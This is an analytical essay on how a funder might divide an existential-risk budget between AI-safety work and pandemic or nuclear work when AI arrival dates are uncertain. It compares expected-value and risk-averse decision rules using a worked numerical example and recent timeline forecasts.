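# Risk-averse decision rules for splitting existential-risk funding when AI timelines are uncertain

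## The funding decision and the example used throughout

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The most discussed candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence that pursues aims its makers did not intend and is capable enough to achieve them. Some foundations, governments and private donors pay for work that makes these disasters less likely. Any such funder has to decide how to divide its money.

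A funder must decide how to divide a budget between AI work, meaning spending to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and other catastrophic-risk work, meaning spending on pandemics, nuclear war and other non-AI catastrophes. The choice is hard because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over. The standard advice for decisions under uncertainty is to maximise expected value, the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. That advice tends to send the whole budget to one side, and many people are uneasy about betting everything on a guess about that date. Philosophers and economists have developed other rules, some of which give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would, and some of which don't require settling on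 a single probability. Working out whether any of these rules gives a funder good reason to divide the money requires exact definitions and a worked case.

The two kinds of work overlap. An AI system that helps a scientist analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which traces similar links from AI to cyberattack and nuclear stability. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can make a pathogen by following a chatbot's instructions, guards against both AI misuse and pandemics. A funder has to assign such a project to one category, and the natural way to choose is by the purpose of the grant.

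### Why the arrival date matters

Pandemic and nuclear projects provide protection year by year, so their value depends on how many years there are to protect. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war is 0.5% a year (an invented figure) and a programme cuts this chance by a tenth, starting three years from now. Over 40 years, the programme lowers the total chance of such a war by about 1.5 percentage points. If transformative AI arrives in five years and ends the period in which the war would matter, the programme has only two years to work and lowers the chance by about 0.1 points. For the same cost, the benefit is roughly a sixteenth as large. A contributor to the online discussion *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects* reasoned this way when comparing AI work with alternate foods for use after a nuclear war, and so counted only about 20 years of benefit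 from the food.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that AI closes the period of exposure, either by going so badly that later catastrophes no longer matter or by going so well that it brings defences against pathogens and missiles. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes a view quite common among people who focus on AI risk, that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and that AI that reliably does what people intend would end it. But Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give at least one version of this view a low credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim), because its assumptions are so contested. A funder who shares this doubt should expect a pandemic programme to remain useful after transformative AI arrives, at least if humanity survives the arrival. Early arrival would then reduce the programme's value by less than the calculation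 implies.

AI work, by contrast, is worth more if transformative AI comes soon, though the effect is less automatic. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that AI arriving soon will probably resemble the systems researchers can study today, so safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to apply to it. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, grants in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that work aimed at early arrival is also more neglected and more concrete, and that it bears on the period when society is least prepared. If arrival is decades off, much of today's technical work may be obsolete by then, and other people will have had time to do what the funder would have paid for.

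Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether early arrival makes AI work more valuable overall. It treats the value of preventing an AI takeover as the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Funders who compare timelines often consider only the first factor, but the second can differ between timelines too. Forethought also observes that money spent with early arrival in mind is still useful if arrival is late, because it builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems. Late arrival should therefore reduce the payoff of AI work without eliminating it, though nobody has measured by how much.

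### When transformative AI might arrive

Informed people disagree about the date by decades, and part of the disagreement is about what exactly is supposed to arrive.

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders and researchers who work on existential risk, answered a survey, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. Answers for the 50% date ranged from 2027 to 2045, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

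The survey is also relevant to funding because it asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight lean towards less, while takeover by humans using AI scored +0.78. On misaligned AI, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. One would expect this pattern if beliefs about when AGI will arrive influence views about funding. It is weak evidence that they do, since respondents who expected AGI earlier also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk (the correlation between year and risk was −0.25), and either belief could explain the difference.

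Critics of the survey objected first to its sample. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This answers the objection about memos better than the one about invitations. People who think AGI is far away seldom become leaders in AI safety, so even a fairly run poll of such leaders will lean towards early dates. The same critic's second objection matters more for dividing a budget. Some respondents may have read "more resources" as a wish for the whole field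 to grow, and others as a transfer within a fixed total, where more for one cause means less for another.

In the interview, recorded in July 2026, Ord gave a later median of 2038 for the arrival of transformative AI. He set a high bar, counting only systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the speed of scientific and technological progress. He stressed the spread of possible dates more than the median. He could not rule out arrival within nine months and thought the 2040s entirely possible, so he favours a portfolio of projects with different horizons.

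Larger panels forecast even later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events), collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional (someone better than 90% of colleagues) at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

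Most forecasts from the last months of 2026 give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35–65%. The biggest reason they revised their forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, largely because of AI itself. Less than three months earlier, in their most aggressive model, the chance of such an acceleration was below 4%.

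Others have also shortened their timelines, or already had short ones. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought it was at least most of a decade away. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center said there was a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nothing slows the work. The outlook has spread beyond AI specialists. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years.

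Some people close to the technology disagree. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *Q3.5* forecast, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%. The two debated their views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts that models will surpass humans at much of the engineering within a few years, but doubts that this will make them very different in kind.

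Recent evidence gives some support to the forecasters who expect earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The spring panel also tended to underestimate progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours. But these errors concern measurable tasks over a year or two. They justify moving the panel's dates earlier but don't show by how much, and they do little to settle whether fast progress in software carries over to everything else that a transformation would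 need.

### The running example

A real funder would face many possible dates and many projects, but the example has only two states of the world and two uses for the money. Transformative AI arrives soon in the state called Short, and much later or never in the one called Long. The table shows how much good the whole budget does in each state.

| Use of the whole budget | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
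| AI work | 10 | 2 |
| Other catastrophic-risk work | 1 | 8 |

The funder's credence in Short is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for Long.

All these numbers are assumptions chosen for the example, not estimates about real charities. A reader who thinks AI work deserves a 4 in Long, or other work a 3 in Short, can substitute those values and run the same calculations. The units are arbitrary, but equal steps represent equal amounts of good, so going from 2 to 4 is worth as much as going from 8 to 10. The pattern reflects the reasoning about dates, with AI work doing better if AI arrives early, other work doing better if it arrives late, and each still doing some good in its worse state.

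The credence of 0.6 is also an assumption, but it is within the range of current opinion. Of the summit respondents, 73% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035. If the line between Short and Long is the end of that year, Ord, whose even-chance year is 2038, must give Short a probability somewhat below one half. The expert panel's medians imply, very roughly, a one-in-five chance by 2039 (80% multiplied by 25%). Lifland and colleagues would give a much higher probability than the panel. These figures are not directly comparable because the definitions differ, but a funder who consulted all of these people could defend almost any credence from 0.2 to 0.8.

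Returns are linear: each further 1% of the budget does as much good as the last. Let x be the share that goes to AI work, so that 1 − x goes to the rest. The good done is then

- in Short: 10x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 9x
- in Long: 2x + 8(1 − x) = 8 − 6x

An even split (x = 0.5) yields 5.5 in Short and 5 in Long, while x = 0.6 yields 6.4 and 4.4. Each tenth of the budget moved from other work to AI work adds 0.9 if AI comes early and subtracts 0.6 if it comes late. No value of x is best in both states, so the funder needs a rule for choosing one.

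The example simplifies the decision in three ways. First, it assumes linear returns, whereas real returns usually diminish as the best projects are fully funded. Diminishing returns are a familiar reason to divide a budget, so without them any split has to come from the decision rule itself. Second, the example treats each payoff as certain once the state is known, whereas an actual grant to prevent a catastrophe most likely changes nothing and has a small chance of changing a great deal. Third, it assumes the funder cannot influence which state comes about. Some AI work tries to do this by campaigning for a pause in development, and Lifland and colleagues made their forecast conditional on no major slowdown. For a donor who is small compared with the AI industry, a fixed credence is a fair approximation.

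### Baseline and added good

The table shows the added good in each state, meaning how much better the world is in that state because of the funder's money. The numbers don't include the baseline, which is how good the world would be in that state if the funder gave nothing.

A farming example shows why the two need separate names. A village harvests a baseline of 100 sacks of grain in a wet year and 20 in a dry one. A donor pays for hardier seed, and the added good is 2 sacks in a wet year and 10 in a dry one, so the village ends up with 102 or 30. Someone who cares how the village fares will see the seed as insurance, because it helps most when the harvest is worst and narrows the gap between the years from 80 sacks to 72. Someone who looks only at what the donor achieved will see something closer to a gamble, because the gift adds either 10 sacks or only 2, depending on the weather. A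 risk-averse person could therefore welcome the seed or be wary of it, depending on whether they dislike risk in the village's total harvest or in the amount the donor adds.

The 10 in the top left of the table measures the good that AI work adds in Short, not how good Short is overall. Short may be the more dangerous state, and AI work may achieve a lot there because there is a lot to prevent. Long could instead be the worse prospect, since it could bring decades of exposure to pandemics and war. The example does not specify the baseline for either state. A rule that depends on the spread in how the whole world turns out cannot give a recommendation without those baselines, but a rule that depends only on added good can be applied to the table as it stands.

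### What a rule can recommend

A rule takes the payoffs and a credence and returns a value of x. Both that value and how it changes with the credence matter to a funder, because AI forecasts keep changing. The next table shows three patterns, using illustrative figures that do not come from any particular rule.

| Credence in Short | Everything to one side | Split that follows credences | Bucket-like split |
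|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% to AI work | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

If a rule gives all the money to one kind of work, most changes in credence have no effect on the allocation, but crossing some tipping point reverses it completely. A split that follows credences funds both kinds of work and shifts a little with each new forecast. Its shares need not equal the credences, though they do in the simple version in the table. A bucket-like allocation funds both kinds of work in shares that stay fixed while credences change over a wide range. Without the requirement to fund both, the left-hand column would also qualify, because it shows 100% at both 0.6 and 0.8. Bucket-like shares can still change for other reasons, such as a discovery that doubles what AI work achieves in Short.

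Suppose a foundation had adopted Lifland and colleagues' forecasts and raised its credence in Short from 0.6 to 0.8 in November 2026. If it split its budget by credence, as in the table, it would have moved a fifth of that budget out of pandemic and nuclear work because of one month's evidence. With buckets, it would have moved nothing. A foundation that already had everything in AI work would also have moved nothing, but it would have had no pandemic or nuclear grants to protect.

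## Expected value: why it concentrates money and when it splits it

Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted total. With the running example's credence of 0.6 in Short and a share x of the budget going to AI work, the expected added good is

0.6(1 + 9x) + 0.4(8 − 6x) = 3.8 + 3x.

The expected total rises with x, so maximizing it means spending the whole budget on AI work, which gives 6.8. Spending everything on other catastrophic-risk work gives 3.8, and an even split gives 5.3.

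When returns are linear, no split can beat the better of the two unmixed budgets, because the expected value of a split is a weighted average of theirs. If p is the credence in Short, moving the whole budget from other work to AI work changes the expected good by 15p − 6. At p = 0.4 the change is zero, so every split is equally good. Below 0.4, all the money goes to other risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and above 0.4 it all goes to AI work.

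Near the tipping point, a funder who follows the rule makes a very large bet for a small expected gain. With a credence of 0.41, the funder expects AI work to do about 5.3 units of good, only 0.15 more than other work. The funder must still put everything into AI work, and if AI then arrives late, the money does 2 units of good when it could have done 8. Expected value does not penalize that spread in outcomes. For the same reason, it does not penalize grants for usually achieving nothing. A project with one chance in a thousand of doing 10,000 units of good counts exactly as much as one certain to do 10.

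### Why baselines drop out

The payoff table lists only the good that the funder's money adds, which is enough to find the split with the highest expected value. Suppose that without this money the world would score −100 in Short and 1,000 in Long. Adding these baselines to the payoffs gives an expected total of 343.8 + 3x. The baselines contribute 340 of this whatever the funder does, so the best x is still 1.

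This works only if the funder values each unit of good equally, however well or badly the world is already doing. It also assumes, as the example does, that the money can't affect which state comes about. If a campaign to delay transformative AI lowered the chance of Short by one percentage point, the gain in expected value would be about a hundredth of the difference in value between the two worlds. With the invented baselines, that is 11 units, more than any entry in the table. A funder considering such a campaign therefore has to estimate the baselines.

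### Diminishing returns

Now drop the assumption of linear returns, and suppose the good done rises with the square root of spending, so that a quarter of the money does half the good. AI work then yields 10√x in Short and 2√x in Long, while other work yields √(1 − x) and 8√(1 − x). At a credence of 0.6, the expected good is

6.8√x + 3.8√(1 − x).

At the best split, the next dollar does the same expected good in either kind of work, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. The expected good from the next dollar is proportional to 6.8/√x in AI work and 3.8/√(1 − x) in other work. Setting these equal gives x/(1 − x) = (6.8/3.8)², or about 3.2, so AI work gets 76% of the money. This split does 7.8 units of expected good, compared with 6.8 for putting everything into AI work.

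The same calculation works for other credences, with 2 + 8p in place of 6.8 and 8 − 7p in place of 3.8.

| Credence in Short | AI share, linear returns | AI share, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% |

The funder in the right-hand column still values each unit of good equally, so they are not risk-averse. They split the money only because spending has diminishing returns. The shares also change a lot as the credence changes, so diminishing returns of this kind give a funder no reason to keep fixed buckets.

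How evenly diminishing returns split the budget depends on how sharply the curve bends. The square root makes the arithmetic easy, but it bends sharply, and it guarantees some money for both kinds of work because the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as spending approaches zero. If doubling the spending on either kind of work instead does 87% more good (spending raised to the power 0.9), more than 99% of the budget goes to AI work at a credence of 0.6. A foundation that divides its money evenly because of diminishing returns is making a strong claim about the curve and should have some evidence for it.

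### Large funders and small donors

Few donors give enough to move far along any such curve. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the economist Steven Landsburg's argument that a donor should give the first dollar to the charity where it will do the most good. One dollar barely changes that charity's needs, so the second dollar should go to the same place, and so on until the money runs out.

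An invented case shows where the argument stops working. Other donors have already put $100 million into each kind of work, and the square-root curves apply to everyone's combined spending. At a credence of 0.6, the next dollar does about 1.8 times as much expected good in AI work as elsewhere. Giving $10,000 to AI work lowers the value of the next dollar there by about 0.005%, far too little to close the gap. The next dollar does equal expected good in both only once AI work has 3.2 times as much money as the other work, so any funder with less than about $220 million should give all of it to AI work. A funder with $400 million should give about $357 million to AI work and $43 million to the rest.

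The amount others have already given to each side matters just as much. If AI work had started with $500 million and other work with $100 million, the $10,000 donor should have given everything to other work. Existing funding affects which side a small donor should choose, but it is almost never a reason to split.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, draws a similar line between large and small givers. In simple cases, Snowden argues, donors maximise expected utility by giving to one charity. More realistic cases offer various reasons to give to several, but the most persuasive of them apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical individuals. (Snowden also rejects risk aversion in choices made for other people, which is a separate, moral argument.)

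How quickly returns diminish also depends on the size of the recipient. Tomasik (2013) gives the example of a charity with a budget of about $1 million, which could absorb a few hundred thousand dollars more with nearly linear returns. A start-up, by contrast, may not exist without the first money, and later money may pay for less able staff. Even a fairly modest donor can therefore reach diminishing returns at a single small organisation. This is a reason to fund a second AI safety group, but not to move money to pandemic work unless few good AI safety groups are left to fund.

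Tomasik also guesses that, because returns diminish, a very rich donor's $1 billion would be worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million. Square-root returns would make it worth only 32 times as much. Applying a power curve fitted to Tomasik's figures to both kinds of work, at a credence of 0.6, puts at least 97% of the money into AI work. Tomasik's guess concerned one donor's giving to causes that donor cared about, and it was an upper limit, so returns may fall faster. But part of the decline comes from the donor's limited time to find good projects. Splitting the money between two fields would not fix that and might make it worse, since the donor would have to learn both.

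*How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (Dickens, 2016) recommends that large foundations fund a small set of causes they believe are most effective. A foundation can pick causes that are clearly better than the others, or learn from experience where returns in each cause start to fall. This fits the expected-value calculation better than an automatic split does. A large funder can spend enough to reach the point where returns start to fall, but still has to find out where that point is.

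*Dialogue on donation splitting* points out that if everyone in a community agrees on the best organisation and gives to it, their combined gifts can exceed what it can use well, even if each gift is small. The problem would shrink if every organisation displayed a running total of donations and donors checked it. Without such totals, each donor could split their gift or give everything to one side chosen by a weighted lottery. With enough donors, a lottery that picks AI work 76% of the time produces nearly the same overall split as every donor giving 76% to AI work.

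### Complementary projects and learning

Two projects are complementary if each is worth more when the other succeeds. Projects to reduce different existential risks are complementary because humanity has to survive all of the risks. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, three independent threats have a 98%, 91% and 57% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all three is 0.02 × 0.09 × 0.43, or less than 0.08%. Reducing any one threat achieves little while the others remain so deadly.

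A commenter on Elga's post replied that near-term extinction from any cause is very unlikely, so the interaction almost disappears. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose there are two risks of 50% each, and a funder can cut one by 20 percentage points or both by 10. Cutting one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 35%, while cutting both raises it to 36%, so splitting gives 10% more benefit. If each risk is 1% and the cuts are a hundredth as large, splitting gives only about 0.05% more benefit.

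However, AI risk may not be small. The summit respondents' median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. If all of that risk came from AI, preventing a civilisation-ending pandemic would be worth three quarters as much as it would be without AI risk, because there would be a 25% chance that AI ruined the future anyway. Cutting the AI risk to 20% would raise the value of the pandemic work by about 7%. No ordinary funder could expect to achieve a cut that large, so this complementarity would justify splitting a budget only if the two kinds of work were already almost equally valuable. It may matter more between particular projects. For instance, testing whether a chatbot helps people make pathogens takes both biologists and AI engineers.

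Funding several independent attempts makes sense when one success is enough. Tomasik describes two altruists who each join a start-up with a 3% chance of earning them $10 million to donate, in a case where money beyond the first $10 million would do much less good. The chance of at least one success is 5.9% if they join different companies whose fortunes are independent, compared with 3% if they join the same one. A funder could apply this reasoning to rival approaches to AI safety, though it mostly supports variety within AI work.

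A funder can also spend money to learn. Tomasik compares charitable giving with algorithms that try options that look worse, in case they turn out better than expected. In the running example, other catastrophic-risk work has an expected value of 3.8. Suppose this reflects a 20% chance that the work is worth 11 and an 80% chance that it is worth 2. Suppose also that the funder has the same budget this year and next, returns are linear, and a pilot using 5% of this year's money would reveal which value is right. The pilot would reduce this year's expected good by 0.15 units, because that money would have done more in AI work. But there is a 20% chance that the funder would switch everything next year and gain 4.2 units, which is worth 0.84 on average, so a risk-neutral funder should fund the pilot.

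Most of this spending produces little feedback. A year without a pandemic provides almost no evidence about whether a vaccine programme reduced the risk. Funders can still learn from pilots whether a team delivers its vaccine or whether laboratories adopt a screening tool, so learning is a good reason for small grants outside the favoured field, but it doesn't justify a large permanent share.

### Early and late arrival

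*Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) makes the most developed recent argument for dividing effort by AI arrival date, though it mostly concerns how to divide AI work itself. Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates, and his own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, spread his probabilities widely at the time. He gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By his figures, a plan made only for the most likely term had a 65% chance of targeting the wrong one.

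Ord advises governments, academics and civil society to put somewhat more effort into early arrival than its raw probability warrants, because the world would be least prepared for it. He calls this hedging, but expected value alone can justify it, without risk aversion. Ord gives arrival within five years a probability of about one in five. Suppose, for illustration, that money aimed at early arrival does twice as much good if AI arrives early as money aimed at late arrival does if it arrives late, and that neither does any good in the other case. Multiplying each probability by the good done gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late. If returns diminish logarithmically, the best split is proportional to these numbers, so early arrival gets a third of the money although its probability is only a fifth. With linear returns, all the money would go to late arrival. Broad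 uncertainty about the date is therefore not enough to justify splitting the money without some other reason, such as diminishing returns or differences in what people are good at.

An older argument explains why the returns to early and late scenarios might differ. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) recommends working on risks that might come early, other things being equal, because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will probably work on later risks before they arrive. Only work done before 2028 can prepare for AI that arrives then, whereas people in the 2030s can still do the work that matters for AI in the 2040s. The paper therefore suggested that early AI scenarios might be underfunded even though they were relatively unlikely. Many forecasters have since come to think these scenarios far more likely, which strengthens the case for funding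 them. However, spending on AI safety has also grown, which weakens the case to the extent that the money has already gone to early scenarios.

Ord doubts that people who already work on AI risk need more encouragement to prepare for early arrival. He thinks they hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. His example of a slower project is a book, which takes about five years to have real impact. With a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, gives a wider range for such projects, with losses of 20% or even 50%, which Ord considers easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. (Ord also objects to choosing a plan because it minimises regret.)

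The multiples needed to break even aren't that large. A project that loses 20% of its value has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative, and one that loses 50% has to be twice as good. But the quick alternative benefits from the present neglect of AI safety and governance, and *Broad Timelines* acknowledges that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Ord guesses that if a person's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for them.

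Ord thinks somebody should be working on each plausible arrival date, but no individual has to cover them all. People with a rare chance to found an institution can take it, while others do what is useful this year. This agrees with the result that small donors should concentrate their own money even when the field as a whole should spread its spending.

In a reply posted under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that most people should focus on short timelines. He agreed that forecasts should be broad but thought that the same work does more good if AI arrives early. He argued that work on early scenarios is neglected and is easier to design because the world will have changed less, that these scenarios are more dangerous, and that thinking about events close at hand has psychological benefits. He put the chance of fully automated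 AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI arrives late, and thought that work aimed at late arrival would transfer less well to an early one.

The difference in probabilities explains much of the disagreement. If the chance of arrival within five years is 50%, as on Greenblatt's figures, work aimed at early arrival has the higher expected value if it has any advantage in leverage. If the chance is one in five, as on Ord's, it needs more than four times the leverage. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because Ord's is for transformative AI, a higher bar than automated research. The leverage needed on Ord's figure falls from four times to two if work aimed at early arrival does half as much good in late scenarios as work designed for them, and work aimed at late arrival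 does nothing in early ones.

Greenblatt's claim about transfer is harder to accept for projects whose whole value lies in starting early and growing slowly. Forethought's note on short timelines gives examples, including an AI safety community in China and support for junior politicians who may later hold important offices. Research aimed at next year's models will not produce either. Some efforts aimed at early arrival could also do harm if AI arrives late. For example, a company that believes AI is imminent may build the most advanced systems itself so that a careful developer leads. This may speed up its competitors. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to an objection about work to make the future better if humanity survives. That work may have more leverage if AI arrives late, and he was very unsure how much of the total effort it deserves.

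The argument that short timelines offer more leverage is weaker for funders than for researchers. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if that happened by 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may achieve that larger cut. It doubts that funders can, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a couple of years, whereas a slower transition might let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour. Leaving aside how probable each date is, it advises funders to aim closer to 2035. Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model could easily have reversed the ranking of the dates.

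All of these arguments are about the probability of each date and how much good the money would do if AI arrived then. Greenblatt has written elsewhere that something like maximising expected value, with precise probabilities, is the right ultimate aim, and Ord's calculation for the book is an expected-value calculation. A funder persuaded by either of them can keep maximising expected value and change the numbers in the table. If AI work did 15 units of good in Short instead of 10, the tipping point would fall from a credence in Short of 0.4 to 0.3. If AI work transferred better to Long and did 4 units of good there instead of 2, the tipping point would be about 0.31. If it did 6 units in Short instead of 10, the tipping point would rise to about 0.55, and with linear returns a funder with a credence of 0.6 would still put the whole budget into AI work.

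## Risk aversion about how the world turns out

The baselines don't matter under expected value, but they do under world risk aversion, which is an aversion to spread in how good the whole world turns out to be. A funder with this attitude wants to know which state would leave the world worse off, because help in that state narrows the spread.

### Diminishing utility and the risk function

Economists usually explain risk aversion by diminishing utility. If each extra unit of something adds less utility than the one before, a person who maximises expected utility will take 50 units for certain over an even chance of 25 or 75. For a funder who cares about the whole world, the units measure how good the world is, and diminishing utility means the same improvement counts for less in a world that is already going well.

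Lara Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) defends a different source of caution. A person can value every unit equally and still care more about what happens if things go badly than about what happens if they go well. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), expresses this attitude through a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a weight. The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never fall as the probability rises.

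To apply the rule, list the possible utilities from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Start with the worst, which is guaranteed. Then, for each step up, add the size of the step multiplied by the weight on getting at least that far:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², improvements that happen only in a few good cases lose most of their weight, so the person is risk-averse.

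Buchak's example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the day is cold (a 20% chance), 3 if it is warm (40%) and 6 if it is hot (40%). Its expected utility is 4. For someone whose risk function is r(p) = p², the guaranteed 2 counts in full, the 80% chance of at least 1 more gets a weight of 0.64, and the 40% chance of a further 3 gets a weight of 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 + (0.16 × 3) = 3.12, so this person would give it up for a certain 3.2.

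No utility function can reproduce the behaviour of a convex risk function, as a pair of choices named after the economist Maurice Allais shows. A funder with r(p) = p² first chooses between 10 units for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 10, a 10% chance of 14 and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble scores 9.84, so the funder takes the certain 10. The funder then chooses between an 11% chance of 10 units, which scores 0.12, and a 10% chance of 14, which scores 0.14, and takes the chance of 14. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 10 units replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options. An expected-utility maximiser would ignore a change common to both options, and so could not prefer the certain 10 in the first pair and the chance of 14 in the second.

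### The running example with unequal baselines

When there are only two states, the better one gets the weight r(p), where p is its probability, and the worse one gets the rest. Suppose Short is far worse than Long. The funder's credence in Long is 0.4, so with r(p) = p² Long gets a weight of 0.16 and Short gets 0.84. Leaving out the baselines, which add the same amount to every split, the REU of putting a share x into AI work is

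0.84(1 + 9x) + 0.16(8 − 6x) = 2.12 + 6.6x.

The whole budget goes to AI work. If Long is far worse instead, Short is the better state and gets a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for Long. The sum becomes 5.48 − 0.6x, so the whole budget goes to other catastrophic-risk work.

| Rule and baselines | Weight on Short | All to AI work | Even split | All to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, any baselines | 0.60 | 6.80 | 5.30 | 3.80 |
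| REU, Short far worse | 0.84 | 8.72 | 5.42 | 2.12 |
| REU, Long far worse | 0.36 | 4.88 | 5.18 | 5.48 |

In the last row, a risk-averse funder departs from the allocation that maximizes expected value, but moves the whole budget rather than splitting it. The funder does this to insure against the worse timeline and, because returns are linear, has no reason to stop partway.

One state is "far worse" here if it stays worse however the funder divides the money. This is true of Short if Long's baseline is at least 8 units higher, and of Long if Short's baseline is at least 7 units higher. Between those limits, how the money is divided can determine which state is worse, and the rule can favour a split. But a gap that small would mean that one funder's grants matter as much as the difference between AI arriving soon and decades later.

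The allocation still depends on the funder's credence in Short. A funder maximizing expected value switches to AI work at a credence of 0.4. With this risk function, the switch comes at about 0.23 if Short is far worse and about 0.63 if Long is far worse. A funder who thinks Long is far worse and has a credence of 0.6 is just below the threshold, so a few months of early forecasts could move the whole budget to AI work.

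Which state is worse is disputed. Forethought's estimates of how good the future would be suggest that Short is worse, while the extra decades of exposure to pandemics and nuclear war suggest that Long is.

A funder who relies on diminishing utility needs to know the sizes of the baselines, not just their order. Suppose utility is the square root of the world's total value and Long has a baseline of 100. If Short's baseline is 400, a unit of good counts about twice as much in Long as in Short. That isn't quite enough to reverse the expected-value ranking, so the money goes to AI work. If Short's baseline is 900, a unit counts about three times as much in Long, and the money goes to other work. The REU funder with r(p) = p² makes the same choice in both cases.

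### When the only outcomes are catastrophe and survival

These calculations assume that each state has a single, certain outcome. But humanity may or may not survive in either Short or Long, and for existential risk, accounting for that uncertainty can eliminate the effect of risk aversion.

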